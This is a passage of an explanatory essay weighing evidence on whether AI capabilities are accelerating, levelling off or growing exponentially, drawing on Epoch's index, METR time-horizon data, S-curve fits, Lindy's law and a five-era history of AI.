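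This is good evidence of a trend break on three measures, but weaker evidence about its cause. Several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer each question and how much of their training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Epoch also knew about reasoning models before it chose its curves, much as Perron knew about the 1929 crash. An earlier Epoch analysis, which let a computer search for the date, found that the index had sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year around April 2024, five months before o1 (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*).

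The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. If reinforcement learning used 1% of a lab's computing power, and its use grew tenfold a year while the total tripled, it would need all of the lab's computing power in less than four years. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, and the trend would break a second time, toward slower growth.

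The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and Naam's benchmark figures are estimates based on Epoch's index. Even so, a gap this large means that a 12-hour horizon does not imply the ability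 to do 12 hours of ordinary work.

A second break may have come in late 2025, this time at a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The table gives the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), as multiples of the earlier pace.

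| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The size of the break depends on which models go into the chart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with no change of pace. The faster slope shows clearly only when the chart includes unreleased models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

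If AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI, the process itself has changed, and progress could accelerate hyperbolically, as in Roodman's model of world output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will double again. If the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, each year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, whereas if it doubled every year, the first year would bring two and the third would bring eight. Forecasters would need at least one more clear increase to tell these cases apart.

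### An S-curve centred on June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote.

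The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in ordinary units, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues scored both in ordinary units, which they acknowledge unfairly favours the logistic curve. In ordinary units, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, as for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours, so the result depends almost entirely on the last few models.

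Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a language model's capability is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Because the parts multiply, a new one can keep the total growing almost exponentially while an older one levels off. For example, if three parts each start out growing 10% a year, the total grows about 30% a year at first, then 20%, then 10%, and finally stops growing as the parts level off one after another. They concluded that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They described this as a plausible alternative and did not claim it was a rigorous forecast.

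The simple curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve's upper limit is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to GPT-5 must level off below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. METR had published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the 15 models don't include Opus 4.5. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that on the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, which stayed on the exponential trend. One was Opus 4.6. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above the curve's limit.

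The exponential forecast was also too low. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, extended the long-run trend, added a little for a possible acceleration, and forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026. AI reached half of that within weeks, and in March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

The two-part model is harder to rule out, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. If reasoning had passed its inflection point in June, its percentage growth rate would have fallen to half its initial value by then, and basic ability would have been growing even more slowly. The November record on Epoch's index was above the earlier trend, which is evidence against a slowdown of that size. But a defender of the model could say that another breakthrough had arrived, such as AI's growing role in its own development. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning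 conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

METR doesn't fit logistic curves, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because, as with solar power, the upper limit is hard to estimate from early data.

However, Ge and colleagues also cite a finding by Sinha and colleagues that diminishing gains in per-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete, as in the table of ten-step tasks. Slower gains in basic skills therefore don't imply that time horizons will level off.

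### "Every exponential ends"

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the February S-curve among failed predictions that a trend was about to flatten. Another is the United Nations' birth rate projections for countries where the rate is falling. Year after year, the UN projected that birth rates would level off immediately, but they kept falling.

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. But the slogan gives neither a date nor a level, and the level could be far above human ability. To forecast either one, someone has to know what drives the process, as engineers do when they estimate the top speed of a type of jet engine. For people who say they don't understand what drives AI, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019,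 he gets a median of seven more years. If a trend has already lasted T years, the usual formula for the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s/(T + s)

With T = 7 and s = 2, the chance is 22%.

The Lindy's law estimate depends heavily on when the trend began, which is disputed. If reasoning models started a new trend in September 2024, it was a little over two years old in December 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is almost a half. Lindy's law is a reasonable argument against certainty that the slowdown is starting now, but it can't replace an estimate of how much longer labs can keep adding computing power.

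### Four curves with the same past

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves to METR's data, using item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. All four fit about equally well. The table gives the average forecast date at which models would complete half of all tasks of a given length.

| Ability over time | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
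|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

This doesn't contradict Epoch's finding of an acceleration. Moss mainly used models from GPT-4 onward, so most of the data come from after the break. Adding the older models produced a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The evidence that progress sped up around 2024 is fairly strong, but Moss's four curves don't settle whether it has been exponential since then or is still accelerating.

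In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the horizons depend on the details of the analysis. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the estimates for recent models. The table shows the effect on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use another curve for success against task length | falls by up to 35% |
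| Correct for errors in the estimated length of tasks | falls by perhaps 25 to 40%, very uncertain |
| Treat every task as at most 8 hours long | falls by 10 to 15% |

When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. Rare failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon, and there are too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end. METR (2026) had reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

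Errors of this size have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as Moss estimates, cutting one from 12 hours to 7 moves the forecast by a little over three months. By comparison, the choice between a straight line and a quadratic moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by two and a half years. But errors in task length raise the horizons of the most capable models and hardly affect older ones, so they can steepen the end of the chart and make exponential growth look faster than exponential.

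METR's scale also has a flat stretch. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

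The break in 2024 seems unlikely to be an artefact of this flat stretch, even though models were crossing it at about that time. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities directly and rescaled them, the results almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks quite well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than a day could have flat or steep stretches of their own, which nobody could see in advance.

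Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has units like that. A claim that "AI capability" is growing exponentially, or has stalled, therefore can't be settled as it stands. The narrower claim that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially can be checked, and it holds up well for horizons up to about 16 hours.

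### Five eras of AI

Baciak and colleagues apply punctuated equilibrium to the whole history of AI. They divide it into five eras, named partly after geological periods, and say that each begins when a sudden event makes the previous approach secondary.

| Era | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 1943–1956 | the Dartmouth conference |
| Symbolic programs | 1956–1986 | the collapse of expert systems |
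| Statistical methods | 1986–2012 | AlexNet's success in image recognition |
| Deep learning | 2012–2017 | the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| Generative AI | 2017 to the present | |

They split the last era into four shorter epochs, with boundaries at GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024.

These boundaries are a matter of judgement, because the events include a meeting, a commercial failure, technical advances and a popular product, and no single measure covers them all. Baciak and colleagues call their taxonomy "descriptive" and say ChatGPT was mainly a new way of delivering existing technology. ChatGPT's release was a break in the trend of adoption, whereas AlexNet's result was a break in the trend of performance.

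They do propose a test based on entropy, a measure of how evenly use is spread over different AI systems in different settings. Under this test, a transition occurs when entropy rises faster than some critical rate. But they never give the critical rate or calculate entropy from data, leaving calibration to future work. The test could also miss the events it is meant to find. Suppose ten systems each have 10% of all use, and then one takes 91% and leaves the others 1% each. Entropy falls from 2.3 to 0.5, so a product that took over the market would not count as a transition unless it also spread AI into many new settings.

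Baciak and colleagues cite the April 2024 break found in Epoch's earlier analysis as quantitative support. That date matches none of their boundaries, since it is 17 months after ChatGPT and five months before o1. They attribute the gap to a wider shift in training. More importantly, the index was rising on both sides of the break, by about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. Punctuated equilibrium requires long stretches without net change, and neither the index nor METR's horizons show one. Baciak and colleagues also call the shortening of the intervals between transitions a "defining signature" of punctuated equilibrium, but Eldredge and Gould's theory includes no such shortening. Kurzweil's list of milestones also showed eras getting shorter toward the author's own time.
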